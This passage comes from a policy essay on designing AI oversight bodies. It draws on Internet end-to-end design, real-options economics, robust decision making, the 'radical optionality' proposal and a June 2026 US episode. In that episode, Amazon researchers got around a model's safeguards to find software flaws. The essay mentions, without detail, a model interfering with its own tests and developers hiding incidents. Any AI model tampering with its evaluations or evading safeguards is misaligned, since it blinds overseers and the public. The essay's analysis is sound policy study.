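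Address translation made the move to IPv6 much less urgent by letting computers share addresses. IPv6 also offers no new functions, and a network that adopts it still needs IPv4 to reach everyone else. APNIC rejects the view that the long delay makes IPv6 a failure and points out that the Internet is not a command economy. Companies that had invested in IPv4 had good reason to keep using it, while newer ones, such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, often found it cheaper to build around IPv6.

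A government has more power to force a change than the IETF. It could set a deadline for adopting a new reporting format and fine companies that missed it, so changing the core of a national oversight system need not take decades. An international format would be more like the Internet's core, because no authority could impose a deadline on every country.

The devices that people added to make up for the core's limits have made the network rigid in a different way. Address translators stretched the supply of addresses, and firewalls blocked traffic that looked dangerous. Both examine parts of a packet that routers ignore and may alter or reject anything they do not recognise.

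*Is it Still Possible to Extend TCP?* (Honda, Nishida and colleagues, 2011) measured how much room remained to change TCP. TCP's designers reserved space in each packet for options so that later engineers could add features. The researchers and volunteers sent packets with an unfamiliar option from 142 networks in 24 countries. Devices along the way removed the option on 14 percent of the paths when the packets looked like ordinary web traffic, and on 4 percent when they used a port number not assigned to any application.

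Honda and colleagues concluded that engineers could still extend TCP, but only within tight limits. Their percentages are rough, because many volunteers came from the networking community and 41 of the networks were in Japan. They add that the equivalent options in IP had been unusable for twenty years, because using them made routers process packets slowly.

Entirely new protocols are even harder to deploy. Huston says it is nearly impossible to introduce a rival to TCP, because so many firewalls and address translators recognise only a few established protocols. Application designers have responded by hiding their traffic inside encrypted web connections. QUIC, a newer alternative to TCP, gets past these devices by travelling inside packets of an older protocol and encrypting most of its control information. Huston takes such workarounds as evidence that the end-to-end principle survives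 in a changed form, with more of the work moving to the edges. They also show how much effort designers now put into getting traffic past devices in the middle of the network.

An oversight body with a very small core could prompt similar additions. If it provided no secure way to share dangerous findings, companies and agencies would probably make private arrangements, which later reforms would have to accommodate.

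Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, argue that a protocol stays changeable only if people regularly use the mechanisms for changing it. If nobody uses the "other" box on a reporting form for five years, the agency's database and the companies' software may no longer handle it properly. The agency could submit an invented report of an unfamiliar kind every few months to check whether it reaches someone able to act on it.

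### When the sender does not want delivery

In Saltzer and colleagues' file transfer example, the owners of both computers want the file to arrive intact. But an AI developer may prefer that nobody hear about an incident, because a report could bring lawsuits, lost customers or stricter rules. This difference undermines the analogy where it seemed strongest, in catching failures nobody had foreseen.

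Random faults do not target particular reports. Suppose a faulty reporting system had a 50% chance of losing each report, and ten incidents of a new kind occurred. The chance of losing all ten reports would be 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, so even this system would almost certainly reveal the danger. A developer who wanted to hide the danger could withhold all ten reports.

Clark and Blumenthal point out that a final check of a file can fail because a computer could deliberately corrupt the file and still return the checksum of the correct version. An AI developer's statement that it has reported everything has the same weakness because the developer controls both the statement and the records behind it.

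Clark and Blumenthal proposed replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust". They argued that a function belongs wherever the people who depend on it can trust someone to carry it out, which may be in the middle of the network. They cited credit card companies, which allow strangers to trade by taking on some of the risk. They also noted that parties may disagree about which points are ends and which are in the middle. An AI developer might consider its own safety team an end, but to the public that team is an intermediary whose employer has something to lose. An outside auditor would be better placed, although one that the developer chose and paid might have similar loyalties.

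Officials do not have to check everything themselves. Clark and Blumenthal suggested that they could subscribe to an online service as ordinary customers and see whether it labelled its content honestly. With substantial penalties, occasional checks might be enough. If hiding an incident saves a company an amount G, and officials have a probability p of discovering it, a fine F should deter a company that cares only about money when

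p × F > G

If a company could save $10 million by breaking a rule and had a 1 in 20 chance of being caught, the fine would need to exceed $200 million to deter it. Clark and Blumenthal expected such enforcement to work best against large, identifiable institutions such as banks, and frontier developers fit that description. But an official posing as a customer would see only how the public model behaves. The agency would need access to company records or an employee willing to talk to learn that a model had interfered with its own tests inside the company.

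Some failures are also too serious for partial compliance to be enough. Clark and Blumenthal contrast tax collection, where a government can tolerate some evasion, with surveillance of suspected terrorists, where missing one conversation may defeat the purpose. Routine AI incidents resemble the tax case, because a sample would reveal most trends. Missing a single incident that nearly killed many people would be more like missing that conversation.

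Despite these criticisms, the case for leaving interpretation to specialists still holds, because it depends on what they know and does not require developers to be candid. The case for a simple common format also holds, if the agency keeps practising how to change it. But the core cannot rely on developers to supply complete information. It would also need to verify reports, compare them across companies and receive information from people whom developers do not control. It could do this without a list of expected dangers, so it would remain general. However, it would no longer be very small, and its officials would have more power over companies than supporters of minimal design might like.

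## Real options: putting a value on flexible design

A government that builds a general oversight body pays now for abilities it may never use, such as staff who can investigate any kind of incident. Economists and engineers have developed ways to estimate what such flexibility is worth, building on the idea of financial options.

An option is the right to do something later without the obligation to do it. Suppose an investor pays $3 for the right to buy a share for $40 at any time this year. If the share price rises to $50, the investor can buy at $40, sell at once and keep $7 after subtracting the $3. If the price falls to $20, the investor does nothing and loses only the $3. Bigger price swings make the option more valuable, because they raise the possible gain and leave the possible loss at $3.

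A real option applies the same idea to a practical step. *Architecting/Designing Engineering Systems Using Real Options* (de Neufville, 2002) gives the example of a spare tyre, which lets a driver change a wheel but doesn't oblige them to. De Neufville also argues that the owners of Iridium, Motorola's failed satellite telephone system, could have got much more value out of its satellites if the designers had paid for ones that could also handle data efficiently. The extra equipment would have been worth nothing if the designers had been certain about the future of satellite phones.

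### When waiting has value

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) uses an example to show why a profitable project may be worth postponing. A firm can build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 this year. Next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability.

At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now brings an average profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its average profit is $386 in today's money, even though it gives up a year of sales. The freedom to wait is therefore worth $86.

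This result depends on the firm's uncertainty shrinking and on the building being costly to undo. If the firm learned nothing about the price during the year, waiting would only delay its income, and the profit would fall to about $273. If the firm could sell the factory for the full $800 after a fall in price, building at once would earn about $414, more than waiting would. Pindyck adds that even when both conditions hold, the sales lost by waiting can outweigh the benefit. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build it immediately.

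Environmental economists had reached a similar result in the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports a laboratory experiment that found strong support for Henry's prediction about how people choose when they expect to learn more.

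Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought the business version of the theory together in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proved that their option value and the environmental one are mathematically the same. Let D be the future value of developing a piece of land and P the future value of preserving it, and let E stand for an average over the possible outcomes. Then

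option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

Suppose that developing a piece of land is certain to be worth 60, while preserving it will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. A planner who must decide now compares 60 with an average of 50 and develops the land. If the planner can first wait to learn what preservation is worth, the result is 60 half the time and 100 half the time, an average of 80. The option to wait is therefore worth 20, the difference between 80 and 60. Its value can never be negative, because the planner can always ignore the new information. But waiting may still be a mistake if the land would have earned more than 20 in the meantime.

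Economists have found exceptions to the rule that people who expect to learn more should commit themselves less. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the rule holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but can fail when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

Fisher stresses that postponement has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* likewise concludes that there is nothing to gain from delay if nobody can resolve the ignorance. A government that postpones AI rules without collecting reports or running tests may therefore know little more at the end of the delay than at the start.

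### Building in stages

Governments can postpone a whole project, but they can also divide it into stages, with the option to stop after each one. The New Zealand Ministry of Transport's *Adaptive Investment Management* (2016) gives the example of a city that may need a $1 billion desalination plant during a drought. The city could spend $50 million on a study, $50 million on approvals and $100 million on a site before committing the last $800 million to construction. If rain returned after the study, the city would have lost $50 million instead of $1 billion.

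Planners of a road north of Perth, Australia, did something similar when they did not know whether an iron ore boom would last. They designed the road so that extra lanes and interchanges would be easy to add. The boom faded, and they avoided the cost of the larger road.

Keeping an option open has drawbacks. The Ministry gives the example of houses in Wellington that fell into disrepair on land planners had reserved for a motorway extension. Staging also takes time, which a city may not have if its reservoirs are nearly empty.

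The network researchers Mark Gaynor and Scott Bradner recommend developing technical standards in stages. Their paper *The Real Options Approach to Standardization* compares Internet email with X.400, a rival standard that started with many more features. The first specification for Internet mail was four pages long. Engineers added features such as attachments once people were using the system, and the later specifications ran to well over a hundred pages. Internet email succeeded and X.400 did not, although experts had expected the opposite.

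Gaynor and Bradner also favour systems made of separately replaceable parts. If designers try to improve four parts and two attempts fail, they can keep the two improved parts and the old versions of the other two. In a simple model that Gaynor and Bradner take from the business scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, dividing a system into j parts multiplies its value by √j, so four parts would double it. The model leaves out the cost of making the parts work together, which can be high. An oversight agency could likewise keep its reporting form, model tests and inspection powers legally separate, so that it could replace an outdated test without reopening everything else.

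### Gaynor and Bradner's model

Gaynor and Bradner then asked when a network should let its users experiment and when a central operator should run a service alone. They wanted to put a value on the Internet's end-to-end principle. They derived the answer with colleagues in *The Real Options Approach to Standards for Building Network-based Services* (2001), and the two of them applied it to more cases in *A Real Options Framework to Value Network, Protocol, and Service Architecture* (2004).

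Suppose that n companies each try a different version of a new service, and customers choose the best one. If the values of the versions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected value of the best is

U(n) = V + Q(n) × s.d.

V is the average value of a trial. The standard deviation, s.d., measures how widely the trials spread around that average. Q(n) is the expected number of standard deviations by which the best of n trials exceeds the average. It is zero for one trial and grows more and more slowly as trials are added.

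The model treats the standard deviation as a measure of market uncertainty, MU, because a wide spread means that nobody can predict what a particular version will be worth. A central operator makes only one attempt, which has an expected value of V, but can usually provide the service more cheaply. Gaynor and Bradner call this cost saving the business and technical advantage, BTA. The two designs are then worth

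centralised: V − (cost of the centralised service)

decentralised: V + MU × Q(n) − (cost of the decentralised service)

Since BTA is the difference between the two costs, the decentralised design wins when

MU × Q(n) > BTA

With ten trials, Q is about 1.54. If the central operator has an advantage of 1, decentralisation is the better choice when MU exceeds 1 ÷ 1.54, or about 0.65. The table shows how this break-even point changes with the number of trials.

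| Trials (n) | Q(n) | Break-even uncertainty when BTA = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.40 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten or so trials. In oversight, this would favour letting several groups, though not necessarily a hundred, try different ways of testing for a poorly understood danger.

The formula favours decentralisation in one respect, because it counts only the cost of the winning trial. That may be reasonable for a service provider whose rivals pay for their own failures, but a government that funds ten testing methods pays for all of them. If each of the nine failed methods cost 0.1, the gain from experimenting would have to cover 1.9 instead of 1, and the break-even uncertainty would rise from 0.65 to about 1.23.

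Gaynor and Bradner also assume that the trials are independent, though they acknowledge that real ones probably aren't. Ten oversight teams who trained together and read the same research would tend to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.75 between trials, the gain from choosing the best trial would fall by half, and the break-even uncertainty would double to 1.3.

### Telephones, email and learning

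Two histories serve as evidence for the model. A business that wanted an internal telephone system could install its own switchboard, a PBX, or rent a centralised service, Centrex, from the phone company. When switchboards became computerised, their makers experimented with thousands of features. Customers settled on a few, including caller ID and voicemail, and phone companies added these to Centrex. Centrex then recovered unexpectedly in the mid-1980s. Gaynor and Bradner attribute this partly to lower uncertainty, since by then most people agreed on what a business phone service should do.

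Email followed a similar path. At first every computer that received Internet mail had to run its own mail server. This was expensive overall, but it let any two users try out a change. By the late 1990s email programs offered much the same features, and centralised web services such as Hotmail were growing very fast. These services let people read their mail from any computer, which was hard to arrange with separate servers.

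Both histories fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it. Gaynor and Bradner had no direct measure of uncertainty in either market, and web email might have spread simply because it was convenient. They concede that their framework cannot yet guide technical design quantitatively.

Their forecasts are a better test, and the results are mixed. In 2001 Gaynor and colleagues argued that SIP, a standard for Internet phone calls that lets users experiment, had better prospects than Megaco, a centralised alternative. By 2004 SIP was winning. But the 2004 paper also predicted that firewalls and address translators would have "devastating consequences" for companies hoping to profit from new Internet services. Profitable services such as video streaming have since spread across a network full of both devices. The prediction looks much too strong, though nobody can count the services these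 devices may have prevented.

Learning reduces the benefit of further trials. Gaynor and colleagues multiply uncertainty in each generation of a service by a factor f, which starts at 1 and falls as providers learn what customers want. The total gain from experimenting is MU × Q(n) multiplied by the sum of these factors. With ten trials in each generation, a starting uncertainty (MU) of 0.3 and a BTA of 1, the first generation gains only 0.46. This is less than the BTA, so centralisation looks better. If f falls slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the total gain passes 1 in the fifth generation and the decentralised design becomes better. If f halves each time, the total never exceeds 0.92, so centralisation remains better.

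This calculation counts the extra cost of decentralisation only once. If the central operator saved money in every generation, centralisation would eventually become the better choice, however slowly learning reduced uncertainty. Gaynor and colleagues reason differently but reach a similar practical conclusion, recommending standards that let people experiment at the edges and then move successful services into the centre. They also expect new technology to raise uncertainty again, as computerisation did for switchboards. An oversight agency might therefore take over a reliable cybersecurity test from outside specialists and still need those specialists when models acquired a new ability.

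### An invented oversight example

The same reasoning applies to the choice between general and threat-specific design, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two oversight bodies cost the same to set up, and one threat will arrive that could cause 100 units of harm. The general body averts 60 units whatever the threat is. The threat-specific body averts 90 units if the expected threat arrives, which has probability p, and none otherwise.

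The threat-specific body averts 90p units on average. It beats the general body if 90p is greater than 60, so p has to exceed 2/3.

Now suppose the general body can always adapt in time once it sees the threat. It spends the equivalent of 10 units on specialists and equipment and averts 85, for a net gain of 75. The threat-specific body now has to beat 75, so p must exceed 5/6. The ability to adapt is worth 15 units, so a government should pay no more than that in advance to secure it.

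But the threat-specific body might also be able to adapt. If it guessed wrong, it could retrain its staff and rewrite its rules at a cost of 40 and avert 85, for a net result of 45. Its average result would then be 90p + 45(1 − p), which beats 75 when p exceeds 2/3, so the break-even point is again its original value.

| Design | Expected threat arrives | Another threat arrives |
|---|---|---|
| General, cannot adapt | 60 | 60 |
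| Threat-specific, cannot adapt | 90 | 0 |
| General, can adapt | 75 | 75 |
| Threat-specific, can adapt | 90 | 45 |

Most of the value in this example comes from cheap adaptation, whichever body has it. If the threat-specific body could also adapt for 10, it would end up with 75 after a wrong guess and 90 after a right one, making it at least as good as the general body for every value of p. A general body's option is worth paying for only if its breadth makes later changes cheaper or faster. That is plausible if the body already has staff from several fields and legal access to developers' records, but an agency with a broad mandate and no experts might adapt more slowly than a good cybersecurity agency.

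Timing matters too. If the general body adapted soon enough only half the time, and paid the 10 units only when it did, its average would fall to 67.5. The break-even point for a threat-specific body that couldn't adapt would then be 75 percent instead of 83 percent.

### Probabilities that nobody has

All these calculations need a probability or a standard deviation, which people facing deep uncertainty do not have. Traders in financial options can study long records of past prices, but de Neufville points out that a newly designed system has no such record. He suggests using computer simulations to estimate the risks. Someone still has to assume the odds before a simulation can show what follows from them.

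The New Zealand Ministry of Transport observes that planners usually need only to rank their choices, and that upper and lower bounds on the probabilities are often enough to do this. In the example with two adaptable bodies, advisers who put p at 0.3 and 0.6 would disagree about the threat but both choose the general body, because both figures are below 2/3. If their estimates ranged from 0.5 to 0.9, they could not use this method to choose between the bodies, because 2/3 falls within that range.

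Bounds on p also don't resolve a more serious uncertainty about how much harm the general body would avert. The example assumes 60 units for any threat, including threats nobody has described. No one can verify that figure in advance, and the case for general design depends heavily on it.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Option arguments often sound like arguments for postponing regulation, since a firm cannot recover what it spends on safety equipment. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) shows how strong this effect can be. In its simplest model, a government can pay once to end the emissions of a pollutant whose future harm is uncertain. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives a level of harm at which the government should act. Uncertainty multiplies that level by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is greater than 1 and falls as uncertainty grows.

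With an interest rate of 4 percent and a harm that has no trend but fluctuates by about 20 percent a year, γ is 2, and the government should wait until the harm is twice as great as the ordinary analysis requires. With fluctuations of 40 percent, it should wait until the harm is nearly four times as great as the ordinary analysis requires.

That model assumes that harm rises in proportion to pollution, so it includes no sudden disaster. Pindyck argues that, more generally, environmental damage can also be irreversible, which gives early action what he calls a "sunk benefit". His example in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (2006) is greenhouse gases, which would stay in the atmosphere for many years even after drastic cuts in emissions. Cost-benefit analysis is too favourable to regulation if it ignores sunk policy costs, and too unfavourable if it ignores permanent damage. Pommeret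 and Prieur, in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, also find that the two effects work in opposite directions. Pindyck reports that the economist Charles Kolstad could not say in general which effect was stronger when at least part of a policy's cost was sunk.

Tipping points make the choice even harder. Pindyck says that if damage might suddenly become catastrophic at some unknown level, a government has reason to act earlier and more forcefully, but cannot tell from this how far to go.

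In AI, the developer may be the one who takes the irreversible step. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall the copies. A rule that delays publication for a month of testing keeps both publication and refusal possible. Such a rule is easier to defend with option theory than a permanent ban or an unrestricted release. The theory is less useful when a rule imposes large and lasting compliance costs, which have to be weighed against a disaster of unknown probability.

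### When the worst trial matters

Email users could ignore bad programs, so ten failures did little harm as long as one good program survived. This is why Gaynor and Bradner's formula uses the best trial. Safety may depend on the worst trial instead. If ten developers each choose their own precautions and any one of them could cause a disaster, nine careful developers cannot make up for a careless one.

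The normal distribution is symmetrical, so the expected value of the worst trial is

V − Q(n) × s.d.

Suppose the average set of precautions is worth 5 and the standard deviation is 0.65. With ten developers, the best set is worth about 6 and the worst about 4. More variety raises the value of the best set and lowers that of the worst. If only the worst set matters, a decentralised design that also costs more can never beat a centralised one in this model.

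The formula that applies depends on who makes the selection. A public agency that compares ten methods of testing the same model can keep the best. But if ten countries write different rules and a developer can move to the country with the weakest, those rules may prevail. A common minimum standard would limit this loss and still let countries experiment above it.

Selecting the best trial also requires people to recognise it. Someone who tries two email programs soon knows which is better, but an agency that tries two methods of preventing a disaster expected once in fifty years may see no disaster under either. If it cannot tell the methods apart and picks one at random, the expected value is V, so it has paid for the experiments and gained nothing. Frequent small incidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) would give it more to compare.

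### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is the main alternative for people who cannot agree on probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, set out the approach in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts use a computer model to see how each of several plans would perform in hundreds or thousands of different futures, without having to say how likely each future is. They look for the conditions under which a plan does badly, change the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again.

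The decision makers then have to judge whether the conditions under which a plan fails are plausible enough to justify guarding against them. This is still difficult, but they can do it without agreeing on a complete forecast.

Analysts often measure performance by regret, the gap between a plan's result and the best result that any of the plans would have achieved in the same future. Of the two adaptable bodies in the invented example, the general one gets 75 if the expected threat arrives, when the threat-specific one would have got 90, a regret of 15. If another threat arrives, the threat-specific body gets 45 when the general one would have got 75, a regret of 30. A government that wanted to keep its largest possible regret small would choose the general body, and it would not need to estimate p to do so.

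This caution can lead to a worse choice. If p were really 95 percent, the threat-specific body would average 87.75, almost 13 units more than the general one. Supporters of robust decision making can reply that a government with good reason to believe p is 95 percent should use that knowledge, and that their method is for governments without it.

The same approach can test the assumption that the general body copes with any threat. Suppose neither body can adapt, and the general one averts g units of harm instead of 60. Its largest regret is 90 − g, while the threat-specific body's largest regret is g. The general body is the safer choice only if g is greater than 45. A government could get some idea of whether its agency would meet that standard by running exercises with threats the staff had not prepared for.

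Robust decision making still leaves the problem of the incomplete list, because analysts choose which futures to model. They can reduce the problem by varying the features of a threat instead of naming specific threats. One future might contain a harm that spreads within days and leaves no trace in the developer's records, whatever its cause. But the analysts would still miss a danger with a feature that nobody thought to vary.

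The method can also help with deciding when to exercise a real option, which is difficult in practice. The holder of a financial option only has to compare two prices. De Neufville notes that the right moment is much less obvious in engineering, where a city must decide how fast water use has to grow before it enlarges its waterworks. The conditions under which a plan fails can serve as warning signs. For example, if a general oversight body does badly whenever a harm spreads faster than the body can hire specialists, officials can track how long hiring takes and sign contracts with outside experts before the delay becomes dangerous.

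## "Radical optionality": a proposal to build government capacity before rules

In April 2026 Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, proposed a strategy they called "radical optionality", in which governments build the ability to regulate AI before deciding how to use it. Governments would hold back from heavy regulation for now but spend freely on the staff, information and legal authority they might need later.

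### Four assumptions

Winter and Bullock ask their readers to accept four things:

- Somebody may well develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what harm or good will come of them, or how best to govern them.
- A technology that powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably come under some government oversight.
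- Governments need years to build the institutions for this, so they can't wait until the systems exist.

The paper leaves the debate over the ten-year date to other writers. The claim about lead times matters at least as much, because a government that could hire experts and set up secure testing within weeks would lose little by waiting. Its evidence is that both the EU and the US struggle to fill AI posts, because private employers can pay many times more and official hiring is slow.

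If nobody can predict the danger, Winter and Bullock can't be sure which capacities will help. Their plan relies on information and skilled people, which should be useful against almost anything. But in the pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues, broad readiness rarely decided the outcome, though it helped in nearly every scenario.

### Against the market and against precaution

Winter and Bullock concede a good deal to people who want government to stay out. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution that cheap nuclear energy would have prevented. But they suspect that support for a free market in AI usually depends on an unstated doubt that AI will become very powerful. If AI does become that powerful, the public will demand rules, and an unprepared government will write clumsy ones that hurt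 companies too.

Some writers would leave most AI oversight to private regulators, which would compete for AI companies' business. Winter and Bullock like the idea but point out that a competent public office would still have to license the regulators. A voluntary group of companies also couldn't force a defector to follow its standards.

Some scholars argue that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that limits in democracies would not stop research in authoritarian states. They ultimately rely on what they admit is a rough rule of thumb, that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. This rule is least reliable for changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, the case they care about, because history contains so few of them.

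### What governments would build

| Measure | What companies would do | What government would do |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and reporting | Publish safety policies and send sensitive details to an agency | Store and analyse the reports securely |
| Audits | Open their records to auditors | Set up an auditing scheme |
| Whistleblower protection | Leave staff who report serious dangers unpunished | Run an office that can handle secrets |
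| Information sharing | Exchange safety findings with rivals | Clarify antitrust law and build channels between agencies and with allies |
| Definitions that agencies can update | Follow rules whose coverage may change | Keep revising which models the rules cover |
| Evaluation | Give testers access to models | Fund its own testing centre and subsidise independent ones |
| Security of model weights | Meet voluntary standards, perhaps as a condition of federal contracts | Write the standards and share intelligence about threats |

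Publication lets academics and campaigners examine what companies are doing, while confidential reports can include trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Winter and Bullock would leave publication requirements to the states until Congress acts, but would have the federal government run confidential reporting because few states could keep the material secure.

California's law protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job includes assessing or managing such risks. A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Winter and Bullock illustrate the gap in current protections with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws. A company could probably have released such a model to the public without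 warning and without breaking the law, so an employee who objected would have had no violation to report.

Agencies can revise a definition faster than a legislature can pass a bill. Winter and Bullock cite a California bill whose fixed cost threshold would have gone out of date within months. They also recommend if-then commitments, rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs. They oppose blocking state AI laws before a federal replacement exists. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so such a mistake would be hard to undo.

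Most of these measures are general, because reports to an agency and whistleblower disclosures can concern any sort of danger. They require fairly little of companies. But the design is not minimal, since the state would test models, guard secrets and employ more elite researchers than its present duties require. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". They suggest a reserve corps of private experts for officials to call up in an emergency. They think even Britain's AI Security Institute, which gets roughly ten times as much money as its American counterpart, gets far too little.

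### Checking the costs

Winter and Bullock describe the burden on companies as negligible but give no cost figures. Their main example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details.

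Preparing such a report costs more than emailing it, because somebody has to run the safety tests, write up the results and check them for secrets. The biggest developers already do much of this, so the extra cost to them may well be small. Their lack of objection is weak evidence about the cost to a smaller rival, which might have to build a testing team from nothing. Audits and access for government testers would cost everyone more, especially if testing delayed a release.

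The case for public spending rests on expected value. Winter and Bullock argue that a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted would still be justified "a thousand times over" by a 5 percent chance of some benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good transition to transformative AI is worth $100 trillion more than a bad one. A testing programme costs $1 billion and has a 5 percent chance of working, in which case it raises the probability of a good transition by d. The expected benefit is

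0.05 × d × $100 trillion

The programme pays for itself if d is at least 0.02 percentage points, which is a very low bar. To return a thousand times its cost, it would have to raise the probability by 20 percentage points, a lot to expect of one testing programme.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility of harm. If there were also a 5 percent chance that officials would misuse the programme, and misuse lowered the probability by as much as success raised it, the expected benefit would be zero however high the stakes. Winter and Bullock limit their claim to measures that seem likely to help on balance, but the hard part is judging which measures those are, and multiplying by $100 trillion doesn't make that easier.

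Expert staff and legislative time are scarce, as well as money. Two agencies cannot employ the same expert full time, and a Congress that passes 27 laws a year cannot pass every bill on the list. Enormous stakes can justify a large total budget, but they are not a basis for deciding what to do first.

### Resilience as an alternative

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made some of the same recommendations despite a very different forecast. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that AI would transform society over decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. They too wanted governments to collect better evidence, protect whistleblowers and avoid drastic restrictions based on speculation. Their central aim was resilience, which means preparing for harm so that it does less damage.

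Much of that preparation happens outside the regulator. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, and no official has to declare an emergency first. That is an advantage over radical optionality, which depends on somebody deciding to act. But most defences protect a particular target or block a particular method, so a new kind of danger might get past them. They also take time to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have that time, but Winter and Bullock want to be ready in case it doesn't.

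### The American test of June 2026

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, contained pieces of both approaches. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that would work with industry to find and patch software flaws. It also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly barred using the section on this framework to create mandatory licensing.

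The framework was specific to cyber threats. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models it covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would presumably fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

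Events overtook the framework within days. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

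Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the researchers' report at Anthropic's invitation, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. Officials may have known something that was not in the report.

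The Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June, as Fortune (2026) reported, and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The department had obtained several promises from Anthropic, including, according to DW, one to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but flags more harmless coding requests. It offered the government earlier access to models, dedicated staff and significant computing power.

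On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to launch it broadly. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that such government control amounted to licensing, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the political right, largely agreed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the new system as the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after the fact. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) noted that the voluntary framework was not yet finished.

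### Would prepared authority have worked better?

A legal power written for AI would probably have done less unintended harm. Export controls restrict access by nationality, which had little to do with a weakness in a model's safeguards, and they also cut off American security teams. A better law could have let officials demand a repair or suspend one function, and required them to give reasons. Anthropic says it supports a statutory power to block unsafe deployments if the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

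More testing capacity alone might have changed little. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Commerce therefore had relevant experts in-house, but the June order did not require it to get their assessment before restricting a model.

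A better law would also have helped less if the motive was political. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of the administration, notes that officials had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February. But it concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same. The controls lasted only 18 days, so a legal challenge would have had to move very fast to matter.

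Four days before the directive, a Just Security article predicted that courts would quickly stop any permit system without plausible statutory backing. Commerce got much of the effect of a permit system by using a power it already had. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to restrain a government by giving it no new authority over AI, because officials who feel they must act will use older powers that may be poorly suited to the task.

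### Deciding when to act

A well-prepared government would still have had to judge whether Amazon's report justified a ban. Winter and Bullock want it to regulate once the need to address "some intolerable risk" becomes clear, but they do not say what would count as such a risk. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) concedes that he cannot promise everyone will agree on when that point has come. One reader commented that deciding when to regulate was the harder problem.

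Anthropic made the same complaint about June, writing that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards. The proposed scale has four parts:

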